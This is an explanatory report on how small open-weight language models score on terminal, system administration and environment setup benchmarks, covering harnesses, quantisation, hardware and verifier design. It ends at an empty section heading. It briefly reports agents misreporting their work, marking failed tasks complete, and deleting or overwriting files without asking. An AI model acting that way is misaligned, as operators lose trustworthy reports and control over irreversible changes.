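# How small language models perform on terminal, system administration and environment setup tasks

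## The work, the models and how the tests score them

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. The agent treats some of this text as commands, runs them and returns the results to the model. Many agents work through the terminal, the text window where an administrator types commands to a Linux machine. Terminal-Bench, a public collection of terminal tasks for agents, gave the reasons at its launch: language models perform best on text, terminal commands give fine control over a machine and usually come with documentation, and a terminal is easy to isolate from anything valuable.

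An agent's model can run in a company's data centre or on the agent's own machine. Running it locally avoids a charge for each request and lets the agent keep working when the internet connection drops, but the model has to be small. Whether such a model can also maintain the machine it runs on depends on how well it handles terminal, system administration and environment setup tasks.

### Five kinds of operational task

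Operational tasks are the jobs that keep a computer usable. The most familiar is installing dependencies, the other software a program needs to run. For example, a script that resizes photographs stops with an error until somebody installs the imaging library it uses, in a version compatible with the rest of the system. Configuring a server means editing the settings of a program that answers requests from other programs, such as which folder a web server publishes and which port (the numbered channel where it listens) it uses. Managing processes means starting, watching and stopping programs, for example making sure a nightly backup doesn't start while the previous one is still running.

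Diagnosing a crash means tracing a symptom to its cause. For example, an administrator finds the database down in the morning and reads in its log that the disk filled up at three. Restoring a broken environment means returning it to a working state, for example after a system upgrade replaces the installed version of Python and half the programs on the machine no longer start.

In practice these kinds of task overlap, and researchers classify them differently. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) divides terminal work into domains to generate training tasks. Its system administration domain covers scheduling, firewalls, backups and monitoring, but it gives resolving package conflicts as an example of debugging. A score for "system administration" may therefore leave out much of what someone who runs servers would expect it to cover.

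When a person is at the keyboard, most of these jobs are a nuisance. An unattended agent has nobody to restart it, and it also depends on several processes of its own, including a server that holds the model in memory, a program that runs the commands and perhaps a database for notes. If the disk fills, the agent can stop and stay down until someone looks. If the model server crashes, the model can't diagnose the problem. An ordinary supervisor program has to restart the server, and someone, possibly the agent itself a week earlier, must have configured that supervisor correctly.

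### What makes a model small

A small model is a language model with up to about 35 billion parameters that can run on one consumer or workstation graphics card once its weights are quantised. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a model that are set during training. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

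The memory needed for a model's weights, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 9 billion parameters takes about 18 GB at 16 bits and 4.5 GB at 4 bits, and one with 27 billion takes about 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs* notes that high-end gaming cards have 24 or 32 GB, so the larger of the small models fit on them only when quantised.

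Real model files are somewhat larger than this arithmetic suggests. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 55.6 GB at 16 bits, close to the calculated size, according to Diario TI's *Alibaba abre Qwen3.8-27B para despliegues en infraestructura propia*. At 4 bits it needs about 17 GB in total, according to unwire.hk's *阿里巴巴推手提電腦專用 AI 只需 17GB 記憶體 領先 Meta 模型 2.6 倍* (2026), while the weights alone would take 13.5 GB. One reason for such gaps is that developers keep some layers at higher precision. Thinking Machines Lab stores most of Inkling 2 Mini's 26.4 billion weights in a 4-bit format and the last four layers in an 8-bit one. It reports a total footprint of about 20 GB in *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), compared with 13.2 GB if all the weights were stored at 4 bits.

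PrismML compressed Qwen3.8-27B to 5.9 GB, or about 1.75 bits per parameter, as reported in HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026). The compressed model still trails the original on agent benchmarks, though by less than PrismML's previous attempt did. A score measured with 16-bit weights therefore doesn't quite apply to the compressed version that fits on a home machine.

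A model needs memory for its context as well as its weights. The context consists of the instruction, the commands so far and all their output. The computer stores intermediate results for each token in an attention cache, which grows as the context fills. Inkling 2 Mini accepts a million tokens, but a Mac with 32 GB may not have room for that many, according to kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*. Terminal work does not always need so much context. Most of the attempts that Pi and colleagues recorded for training fitted within 32,768 tokens, though an agent can use up that many tokens with one command if it prints an entire log file to the screen.

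The memory a model needs depends on its total parameters, which are all the weights it stores, while its speed depends mainly on its active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. In a dense model the two numbers are the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, is named for its 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. All 35 billion must stay in memory because the router may pick different experts for the next token. At 4 bits each, they take up 17.5 GB, which is consistent with the 18 GB in the headline of 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026).

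The design makes the model faster. To produce one token, the computer has to read every active weight from memory, so memory bandwidth limits the number of tokens per second. Thinking Machines Lab assumed a bandwidth of 614 GB per second when it compared the theoretical speeds of small models. At that bandwidth and 4 bits per weight, a dense model of 27 billion parameters reads 13.5 GB per token and cannot exceed about 45 tokens per second. Qwen4-35B-A3B reads 1.5 GB per token and could in theory reach about 410 tokens per second. Actual speeds are lower, and the gap between the two models narrows as the context grows, but it remains large enough to matter when a test has a time limit.

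Inkling 2 Mini has 3.4 billion active parameters, but it passes each token through its middle layers three times with the same weights, for a total of 5.4 billion weight uses per token. The repetition improves reasoning without taking more storage. It does not add knowledge, which Thinking Machines Lab says depends mostly on total parameters. This puts any small model at a disadvantage in work that requires remembering package names and command options, although it can make up for some of the missing knowledge by reading the manual. One of the easier tasks in the first Terminal-Bench tests this ability with a custom encryption tool that no model could have seen in training.

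### The open-weight models of late 2026

An agent can run a model on its own machine only if the developer publishes the weights. Google's Gemma 4 family covers the widest range of sizes. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*, describes a 12-billion-parameter model released in June for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory. Its size falls between two phone-sized models and two larger ones from April. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, and quantisation to about 4 bits cut its memory needs from over 55 GB to under 20 GB, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). OpenAI's older gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 GB, as Klotz reported in *OpenAI intros two open-weight language models that can run on consumer GPUs*. OpenAI had released no successor by late November 2026, according to Xataka's *Hay un modelo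 de IA local que está causando furor*.

| Model | Weights published | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Weights at 4 bits, by arithmetic (GB) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B (Alibaba) | December 2026 | 35 | 3 | 17.5 | 智东西 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab) | November 2026 | 26.4 | 3.4 (5.4 with repeats) | 13.2 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | August 2026 | 27 | 27 | 13.5 | Diario TI |
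| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 30 | 30 | 15 | The Indian Express |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | April 2026 | 31 | 31 | 15.5 | Gangwar |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (Google) | April 2026 | 26 | about 4 | 13 | Gangwar |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 20 | 3.6 | 10 | Klotz |

Mistral released its Ministral 3 models, which start at 3 billion parameters, in December 2025, according to Semafor's *French AI startup Mistral goes small with stronger AI models* (2025). 智东西 counts Nanbeige4.3-33B among the current rivals of Qwen4-35B-A3B. Research lags behind these releases: the models that Pi and colleagues trained in 2026 were based on the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen3, a generation that Alibaba has since replaced several times.

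### One pass through the agent loop

The harness is the program that passes the model's commands to the shell (the Linux program that executes typed commands) and returns the output to the model. Terminal-Bench calls this program the agent and uses "harness" for the software that runs the whole test. Its reference version of this program, Terminus 2, is deliberately simple, and Pi and colleagues reproduce its prompt in full. Suppose a website has gone down and the harness is Terminus 2.

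1. The harness sends the model the instruction ("the site on port 8080 no longer answers; get it working again") together with the current contents of the terminal.
2. The model replies in JSON, a structured text format, with an analysis of the situation, a plan and a list of commands. The first command might print the last lines of the web server's log.
3. The harness types the command into the terminal, waits, and copies what appears. In this case the log shows that the port is already in use.
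4. The harness sends that output back, and the model writes the next command, which looks up the process holding the port. Later rounds stop that process, start the web server and request a page to see whether it answers.
5. The model marks the task as complete, and the loop ends. It also ends if time runs out first.

The model chooses how long to wait after each command. The prompt tells it that a tenth of a second is recommended for immediate commands such as listing a folder, and that it must never wait more than 60 seconds. During a long installation, it is supposed to send an empty command and check again, as often as necessary. Because the harness sends raw keystrokes, the model can also press Ctrl+C to interrupt a program, or get stuck inside one. In an early Terminal-Bench example, GPT-4.1 had to build a Linux kernel from source. It installed a text editor that takes over the whole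 terminal window, failed to operate it, and gave up without trying another tool.

The last step of the loop is the weakest because the "complete" status comes only from the model's own output. Thinking Machines Lab warns that Inkling 2 Mini, as an agent, may misreport what it has done, delete or overwrite files without asking, and repeat steps without making progress, especially while debugging. According to kv.by, the company advises isolating the agent, requiring confirmation before anything irreversible, and capping the number of steps. An unattended agent can be isolated and its steps capped, but nobody is there to confirm its actions.

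The harness, or agent program, also affects results, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports scores on terminal tasks for each pairing of model and harness. A model that does well with one harness may do worse with another that expects a different reply format.

### The parts of a test task

A typical Terminal-Bench task has four parts, and most tests of operational work have similar ones. The instruction is a text file that states the goal in ordinary language. The container is an isolated, disposable Linux system, built afresh for each attempt from a recipe called a Dockerfile. For the website task, it would contain the web server and the stray process on its port. The verifier is a script that inspects the system's final state to check whether the task is done. For the website task, it might request the page, compare its text with the expected text, and check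 that the site's files are intact. The reference solution is a script that solves the task. It is hidden from the model and shows that a solution exists and that the verifier accepts it.

Generated tasks often lack a reference solution. Pi and colleagues left solutions out of their training tasks because writing correct ones without human checking was too difficult, so some of the tasks may be impossible. They also weighted the tests so that an unfinished task could earn partial credit. Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks solved, which is stricter because it gives no credit for partial work.

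A verifier tests only the conditions its author included. If it checks only that a web page loads, a model can pass by starting the web server by hand, even though the server will not start again after a reboot. Containers share the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, so driver and boot faults are hard to reproduce inside them.

It also matters whether the harness runs inside or outside the container. Terminus runs outside and operates the container from there. Terminal-Bench also lets testers install an agent inside the container, but warns that such an agent will fail where the environment does not allow the installation. It gives outdated Python versions and broken networking as examples of problems that an outside program can work around. An agent that maintains its own machine runs on that machine, so the fault it has to repair may also stop its harness from starting.

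### Timeouts and repeated attempts

Besides the wait after each command, a test usually sets a timeout for the whole task, and unfinished work normally counts as failure, however close it was. This can be a problem for models that run locally. At the theoretical speeds above, writing 30,000 tokens in one attempt would take about 11 minutes for the dense model of 27 billion parameters and a little over one minute for Qwen4-35B-A3B, not counting time spent waiting for downloads. A model can therefore fail because the computer is too slow, and a result from data-centre hardware may not hold on a home graphics card.

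Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The basic measure, pass@1, is the share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Testers commonly repeat the whole set of tasks and average the results, as Epoch AI describes. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a given task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

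Pass@1 and pass@5 can differ widely. If a model always solves the same half of the tasks and never the other half, both scores are 50%. If it has an even chance of solving every task on each attempt, its pass@1 is still 50%, but retrying raises its pass@5 to $1-0.5^5$, or about 97%.

Even that gain depends on test conditions that working machines mostly lack. In a test, the verifier identifies the successful attempt, and each attempt starts in a fresh container. On a live server, a failed repair leaves its changes behind, and the second attempt starts from there. For an unattended agent without backups to restore, pass@1 is therefore the better guide. Even an agent with a 90% chance of success on each job completes ten independent jobs without a failure only about 35% of the time.

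## Scores on general terminal benchmarks

Developers increasingly report a Terminal-Bench score when they release a language model, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), an independent leaderboard. This makes it the easiest benchmark for comparing small models with large ones. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model, has scored from 25% to 62% depending on the harness, the time limit and the computer, so comparisons need care. Many of the tasks also have little to do with keeping a machine running.

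### From Terminal-Bench 1.0 to 4.1

Terminal-Bench (2025) published its first 80 tasks in May 2025 to help developers find out how well their agents use a terminal. Many of these tasks return in later versions. According to Snorkel AI, a data company, Stanford University and the Laude Institute led the work on version 2.0, and nearly 100 developers contributed. Snorkel rated the difficulty of the contributed tasks and analysed how frontier models (the most capable at the time) fail at them.

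Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, which range from training models to system administration. In one task, the model has to train a classifier for Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 MB and correctly classify at least 62% of a private set of reviews.

In May 2026, version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that in nine of them, something outside the container had changed since the team built the benchmark. Eight tasks allowed too few resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Others had instructions that did not match their tests. One, for example, asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests expected output from Spark SQL. Most of the model and harness pairs that the team reran scored higher after the repairs, and the largest gain was 12.1%, for Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's harness Claude Code. Scores on 2.0 and 2.1 are therefore not strictly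 comparable. The repairs may also have made the test slightly less like real maintenance, where software from the internet keeps changing and the agent has to cope.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains, which were made harder because the best models soon clustered near the top of version 2.1. Some tasks are close to operational work and produce a database snapshot or a virtual machine image, while others produce a music score or a CAD file. The best result at launch was 34.4%, by GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex harness.

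Version 4.0 contains no new tasks. The Terminal-Bench team now raises the first digit of the version number whenever testers have to run all attempts again. The team removed eight tasks, leaving 66 by Snorkel AI's count. It also repaired 19 tasks and gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. On 24 November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 70.6%, according to AnotherWrapper's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). Newer models, longer time limits and repaired tasks all contributed to the rise from 34.4%, so it does not measure progress in the models alone. Snorkel AI already lists results for version 4.1, where the leading agent solves 71.2%.

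### Scores by size and generation

*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Alibaba's Qwen models on Terminal-Bench as baselines for a training experiment. "Untrained" here means that the models had received no extra training on terminal tasks since Alibaba released them. Each model attempted every task three times, using the researchers' own harness and the default time limits. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for the other models in the table come from the official leaderboard, and the researchers used the better result from two simple harnesses.

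| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | Terminal-Bench Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.5 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16.5 | 15.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.0 | 20.5 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7 | 43.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 11.5 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18.7 | – | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | – | 60.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 31.9 | – | – |
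| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4 | – | – |

A model's generation matters at least as much as its size. Qwen3-8B solved less than one task per run on average, while the slightly larger Qwen3.5-9B solved about 19. Size still matters within a generation, especially among the smallest models, and a model with 2 billion parameters is close to useless for these tasks. Going from 2 to 4 billion parameters multiplied the score by eleven, while going from 4 to 9 billion added 4.5 points.

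Qwen3.6-27B scored more than ten points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, the cheaper models that Anthropic and OpenAI offered in 2025, but the harnesses differed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored below Qwen3.5-9B despite having 120 billion parameters.

In February 2026, the OpenThoughts-Agent team published Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 tasks to help developers compare successive versions of an agent. Small models score much higher on it than on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, solves about half of the Lite tasks but only a fifth of those in 2.1, so a small model's "Terminal-Bench" score is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used.

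### Later small models and the frontier

Vals AI has tested newer models on version 2.1, nearly all of them with Terminus 2. The table shows a selection from its leaderboard of 1 October 2026.

| Model | Score (%) | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.6 | 270,000 | 6 min 23 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.3 | 292,000 | 4 min 34 s |
| Kimi K3 | 80.9 | 244,000 | 10 min 9 s |
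| Qwen3.8-27B | 58.4 | 1,120,000 | 14 min 53 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 607,000 | 11 min 44 s |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.7 | 284,000 | 11 min 13 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.8 | 992,000 | 10 min 49 s |
| Laguna XS.2 | 25.8 | 3,300,000 | 20 min 19 s |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.9 | 847,000 | 17 min 8 s |

Qwen3.8-27B solved the equivalent of 52 of the 89 tasks, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and far more than Haiku 4.5. All three used the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 78 tasks, so Qwen failed more than three times as many (37 against 11).

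The small model also used about four times as many tokens per task as Opus 5.5 and took more than twice as long. Vals AI lists its cost per task as $0.68, compared with $0.50 for Opus 5.5. An agent that runs the model itself avoids this charge but still has to process all those tokens, probably on slower hardware.

Laguna XS.2 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning did much worse. Their names suggest they are small models, but Vals AI does not list parameter counts, so they may not be. The leaderboard has no results for Muse Glimmer, Inkling 2 Mini or Gemma 4. Vals AI has stopped running version 2.1 on new releases, so Qwen4-35B-A3B is unlikely to appear there either.

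In July 2026 the official Terminal-Bench leaderboard listed 13 results on version 2.1 that its team had verified, none of them for a small model. The launch results for version 3.0 don't include a small model either. The lowest score there was GLM 5.2's 5.1%, or about four of the 74 tasks. Its predecessor, GLM-5, has 744 billion parameters. On version 2.1, Vals AI measured GLM 5.2 at 67.8%, nine points above Qwen3.8-27B. If GLM 5.2 also outscores Qwen3.8-27B on the harder tasks in version 3.0, Qwen3.8-27B would solve no more than about four of them.

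### Why Qwen3.6-27B has two scores

Alibaba reports a score of 59.3% for Qwen3.6-27B on version 2.0, nearly 17 points above the score Ivison and colleagues measured. According to a footnote in the model card, Qwen, Alibaba's model team, used Terminus 2, allowed three hours per task, and provided 32 processor cores, 48 GB of memory and a context of 256,000 tokens. It averaged the score over five runs. Ivison and colleagues kept the default time limits and used a shorter context, which they name as one reason their results may be lower than the best possible.

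A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face tested the same model with Terminus 2 under both kinds of conditions (zhiyuanhusf, 2026, *TB2 evaluation progress*). With 24 processor cores, 48 GB of memory and twelve times the normal time limits, the model solved roughly 58–60% of the tasks, close to Alibaba's figure. With each task's own limits, it solved about 45.5%, close to the figure from Ivison and colleagues.

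Each task in this test got only one attempt per configuration. Under the generous limits, some tasks ran for 8 to 14 hours or got stuck, so between one and four of the 89 never produced a result. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 14 points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on a benchmark of software bugs and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Most of the difference between 59.3% and 42.7% therefore seems to come from time and computing resources, and the harness, the context length and chance can account for the rest.

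The generous scores are still useful for comparing models. On the same model card, Qwen3.5-27B scores 41.6%, almost 18 points below Qwen3.6-27B, which is one generation newer and the same size. Google's Gemma 4 31B scores 42.9%. Mixture-of-experts models do somewhat worse than dense ones. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, scores 51.5%, about eight points below Qwen3.6-27B. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026), a blog post that collects such figures, reports a gap of about nine points between the two larger Gemma 4 models but only one point between the corresponding Qwen3.5 models.

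The better score to use as a guide depends on the job. A home agent installing software overnight can take hours, as in Alibaba's test, but it rarely has 32 processor cores. During an outage, it has neither that much time nor that many cores.

### Memory, processing power and download speed

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model with one harness on the tasks of version 2.0 in six settings that differed only in computing resources. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the memory listed for its task, and the loosest had no limits. The score was 6 points higher in the loosest setting than in the strictest.

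Giving the model up to about three times the listed resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of attempts that broke down for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of those attempts would have failed anyway. With more than that, the model began to solve tasks it could not solve before, because it could install large packages and run programs that need a lot of memory.

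In one task, for example, the model has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical description of how several quantities depend on each other. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data analysis. When the memory limit is tight, the container runs out during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs little memory. An agent that shares a computer with its model server has the same problem, because the server already uses much of the memory.

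Download speed can affect the score too. Ivison and colleagues ran some tests on Daytona, a service that rents out isolated containers, and others on their own machines. Installations often finished faster on Daytona, so fewer attempts ran out of time. They don't report this effect separately. Their scores for the same models on versions 2.0 and 2.1 differ by only about a point, but both the tasks and the containers changed, so the effects could have cancelled out.

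Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. By that standard, the 1.1-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too small to show which model is better, but the 29-point gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 is well above the threshold.

### Harness effects

Small models are sensitive to the required command format. Ivison and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on Terminal-Bench Lite with four harnesses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 with three of them.

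| Harness | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 49.4 | 60.8 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 44.9 | 61.4 |
| Terminus 2 | 37.9 | 56.1 |
| OpenHands | 29.0 | – |

The small model scored 11.5 points lower when the researchers replaced their own harness with Terminus 2, and Haiku scored about five points lower. The Haiku comparison is less certain because it used an earlier version of their harness and the Terminus 2 result has a standard error of 3.9 points. The researchers attribute the drop to Terminus 2 requiring raw keystrokes and a more complicated format. Their own harness, based on mini-SWE-agent, takes ordinary shell commands.

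Small models with more parameters have similar trouble. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), a report by an individual developer, gives results for Qwen3.6-27B on version 2.0 with three harnesses. The model solved 42.7% of the tasks with Pi, which has only four tools, 34.8% with Codex and 24.7% with OpenHands. The developer encountered malformed commands and poor support for local models with Codex, and combined repeated attempts to get its score. The OpenHands run used 8-bit weights and the other two used 4-bit weights, so lower precision can't explain why OpenHands came last.

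No harness is best for every model. The same report cites leaderboard results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on version 2.0, where OpenHands scored 41.5% and Terminus 2 scored 35.2%. With Qwen3.5-9B on the Lite tasks, Terminus 2 did better than OpenHands. A harness's results with a large model are therefore a poor guide to its results with a small one.

Even the same model and harness can get very different scores from different testers. On version 2.1, GPT-5.5 with Codex scores 83.4% on the official leaderboard but 57.3% in Vals AI's tests. With Terminus 2, GPT-5.5's scores are close (78.2% and 76.4%), so the gap probably comes from how each tester set up Codex.

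Harnesses with similar scores can also use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, with three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. For each model, the share of solved tasks differed by no more than 8 points between harnesses, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Extra tokens raise the bill for a cloud model. On a home graphics card they take extra time, and the agent may miss a time limit that it would otherwise have met.

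### Quantised models on home hardware

Most of the scores so far come from data-centre hardware. Ivison and colleagues, for instance, ran their models on an H200, a server GPU. An exception is *Providers* (2026), from the developers of the agent program Fizeau. It reports results up to 13 May 2026 for Qwen3.6-27B on version 2.1, run with the same harness on several machines.

| Where the model ran | Weights | Tasks solved | Median time per attempt | Tokens written per second |
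|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | not stated | 55 of 89 (61.8%) | 569 s | 46.8 |
| Mac with M2 Ultra, 192 GB | 8-bit | 31 of 81 (38.3%) | 930 s | 15.4 |
| RTX 3090 Ti, 24 GB | 3-bit | 24 of 75 (32.0%) | 487 s | 18.2 |

This score is for a quantised model on a consumer gaming card, the RTX 3090 Ti, and is about half of what the same model reached in the cloud. The cloud model had more attempts, and Fizeau counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The extra attempts do not explain the gap, because the share of successful attempts was also about twice as high in the cloud (64.5% against 32.4%). The 14 missing tasks do not explain it either. If the model on the gaming card had solved all of them, it would have reached 38 of 89, well below the 55 solved in the cloud.

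However, another of Fizeau's tables lists the same RTX 3090 Ti setup at 71.0%. The two tables presumably count different attempts, but because they conflict, the 32.0% figure is provisional. The table with the 71.0% score also lists a 4-bit version of the model on similar local hardware at 34.1%.

Quantisation is probably only part of the cause, because the Mac used 8-bit weights and still scored more than 20 points below the cloud service. Speed is another likely factor. Before writing each command, a model has to process any context that the server has not kept from earlier steps. Fizeau's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports contexts of 50,000 to 150,000 tokens per step and finds that, on one of the local machines, reading the context takes longer than writing the answer. The Mac typically took ten seconds to produce its first token, while the cloud service took less than one. Fizeau also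 suspects that the harness and the software that serves the model lowered the scores.

Several local setups barely worked. On a laptop with an RTX 5090, one combination of model and serving software produced no tokens in any of 267 attempts. Another produced a real exchange with the model in only 7 of 88 attempts. Fizeau treats these as unfinished setups and draws no conclusions about the model from them. An agent that hosts its own model would have to get past the same problems before it could do any work.

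Qwen3.6-27B's score of 42.7% with Pi is a more encouraging result for 4-bit weights. The developer also stored the model's attention cache at 4 bits to save memory. The score is the same as the one from Ivison and colleagues, but it came from a single run with a three-hour limit, and the report describes the hardware only as "GPU / Cloud". The result suggests that a 4-bit model can do this kind of work when it has plenty of time, but it doesn't establish how fast the model would be on a home graphics card.

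### How failed attempts end

The analysis by zhiyuanhusf indicates that in most failed attempts, Qwen models marked the task as complete although the verifier rejected the result. These attempts commonly ended after 25 to 27 steps, far below the limit of 100, so the models had plenty of steps left to check their work. On an unattended machine, a wrong solution that the model considers correct is more dangerous than an attempt that stops with an error.

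Many of the failed solutions ran without crashing but produced the wrong output. In about a quarter of the failed tasks, the solution passed at least 70% of the verifier's checks. A person reviewing such a result might fix it in a few minutes, but an unattended agent wouldn't detect the error. On a server, for example, a nightly backup job could leave out one folder without anyone noticing until they need to restore it.

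The same behaviour reduces the benefit of longer time limits, which help a model that is still installing or calculating at the deadline but not one that has already declared its attempt finished.

### What an overall score can show

Suppose a share $s$ of a benchmark's tasks is operational and a model solves a share $S$ of all tasks. Its score on the operational tasks alone can then lie anywhere between

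$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{S-(1-s)}{s}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\ \frac{S}{s}\right).$$

If one task in ten is operational, Qwen3.6-27B could have scored 42.7% whether it solved all of the operational tasks or none. Even Claude Opus 5.5 could have scored 87.6% without solving any. Only very low scores narrow the range much. Under the same assumption, Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.9%, solved at most 9% of the operational tasks.

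Such extremes are unlikely in practice because terminal tasks share many skills. A model may have to install packages before it can fit a Bayesian network, and it has to find files and respond to error messages when it trains a text classifier. A model that does these things reliably will probably also be better at configuring a server. But it can score well without ever having to keep a service running overnight or recover a machine that no longer starts.

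Technical restrictions can keep operational tasks out of a benchmark score. Ivison and colleagues left out a version 2.1 task that asks the model to configure a web server for Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Their containers did not give the remote login service the system privileges it needs. For similar reasons, they dropped four tasks from Terminal-Bench Lite, including one about how new files inherit access permissions. Their scores for these two benchmarks therefore exclude some of the work that an administrator would most want tested.

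## Server configuration, databases and background processes

A service is a program, such as a web server, database or remote login server, that runs in the background and answers requests. It has to find its settings, have permission to read its files, start unattended and be running when a request arrives, possibly days after the model has finished its work. Few terminal tasks test all of this, and few published results on such tasks come from small models.

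### System administration scores in Terminal-Bench

Nine of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are system administration tasks. Pi and colleagues reported results by category for three sizes of Qwen3 and for Nemotron-Terminal, the models they made by training Qwen3 on recorded terminal work. Their percentages are consistent with five attempts per task, or 45 in this category, and the success counts in the table were calculated from that total.

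| Model | System administration (%) | Successes in 45 attempts | All 89 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.7 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.7 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 22.2 | 10 | 13.0 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-14B | 28.9 | 13 | 20.2 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 31.1 | 14 | 27.4 |

Qwen3-8B, the smallest Qwen3 model, did best of the three untrained ones, but it led by only three successful attempts, which could all have come from a single task. By the same count, it succeeded only 11 times in the whole benchmark, and more than half of those successes came from these nine tasks, a tenth of the total. At least two of the nine must therefore be fairly easy.

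Among the trained models, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters doubled the overall score but added only four successes in system administration. Nine tasks are too few to show that size matters less for system administration. Even the best of the six models failed more than two thirds of its attempts, which is far too many for an unsupervised agent.

All six models belong to the Qwen3 generation. Newer small models such as Qwen3.6-27B do much better overall and are probably also better at system administration.

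Qwen3 did similarly badly on a benchmark of server-side web programming (backend), which also involves configuring the environment. According to Neurohive's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Leads on Comprehensive Backend Benchmark*, Qwen3-8B scored 8.3% and Qwen3-32B 8.9%, so four times as many parameters made almost no difference. The much larger GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each reached about 50% with OpenHands. Small models often failed at basic file system navigation, while large ones got further but had trouble installing dependencies.

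The harness mattered there as well. With mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 fell below 20%.

### Checking that a service works

The Terminal-Bench task configure-git-webserver requires the model to set up a web server for Git, and also involves OpenSSH, the standard remote login server for Linux. A verifier that only checked for the right settings file would accept a server that had never started. A thorough verifier would check that it could log in, send a changed file through Git and get the page from the web server.

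For some of their training tasks, Ivison and colleagues use a thorough verifier that sends requests to the service the model started and checks the replies. The requests can use several protocols, such as HTTP for web pages and SMTP for email, and each additional protocol makes the task harder.

Generated tasks often have much weaker verifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the 14,601 tasks in the first version of the researchers' training set and judged 76.4% of the verifiers so weak that a model could pass without completing the task. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol to repair most of these verifiers.

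Permissions are also hard to check by reading settings. The Terminal-Bench Lite task acl-permissions-inheritance concerns access control lists, which give several users and groups different rights to the same folder. An administrator might use them to let everyone in a team open whatever a colleague saves in a shared folder. Testing them properly means creating a file as one user and opening it as another, which requires working user accounts in the container.

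### Tasks that rootless sandboxes cannot run

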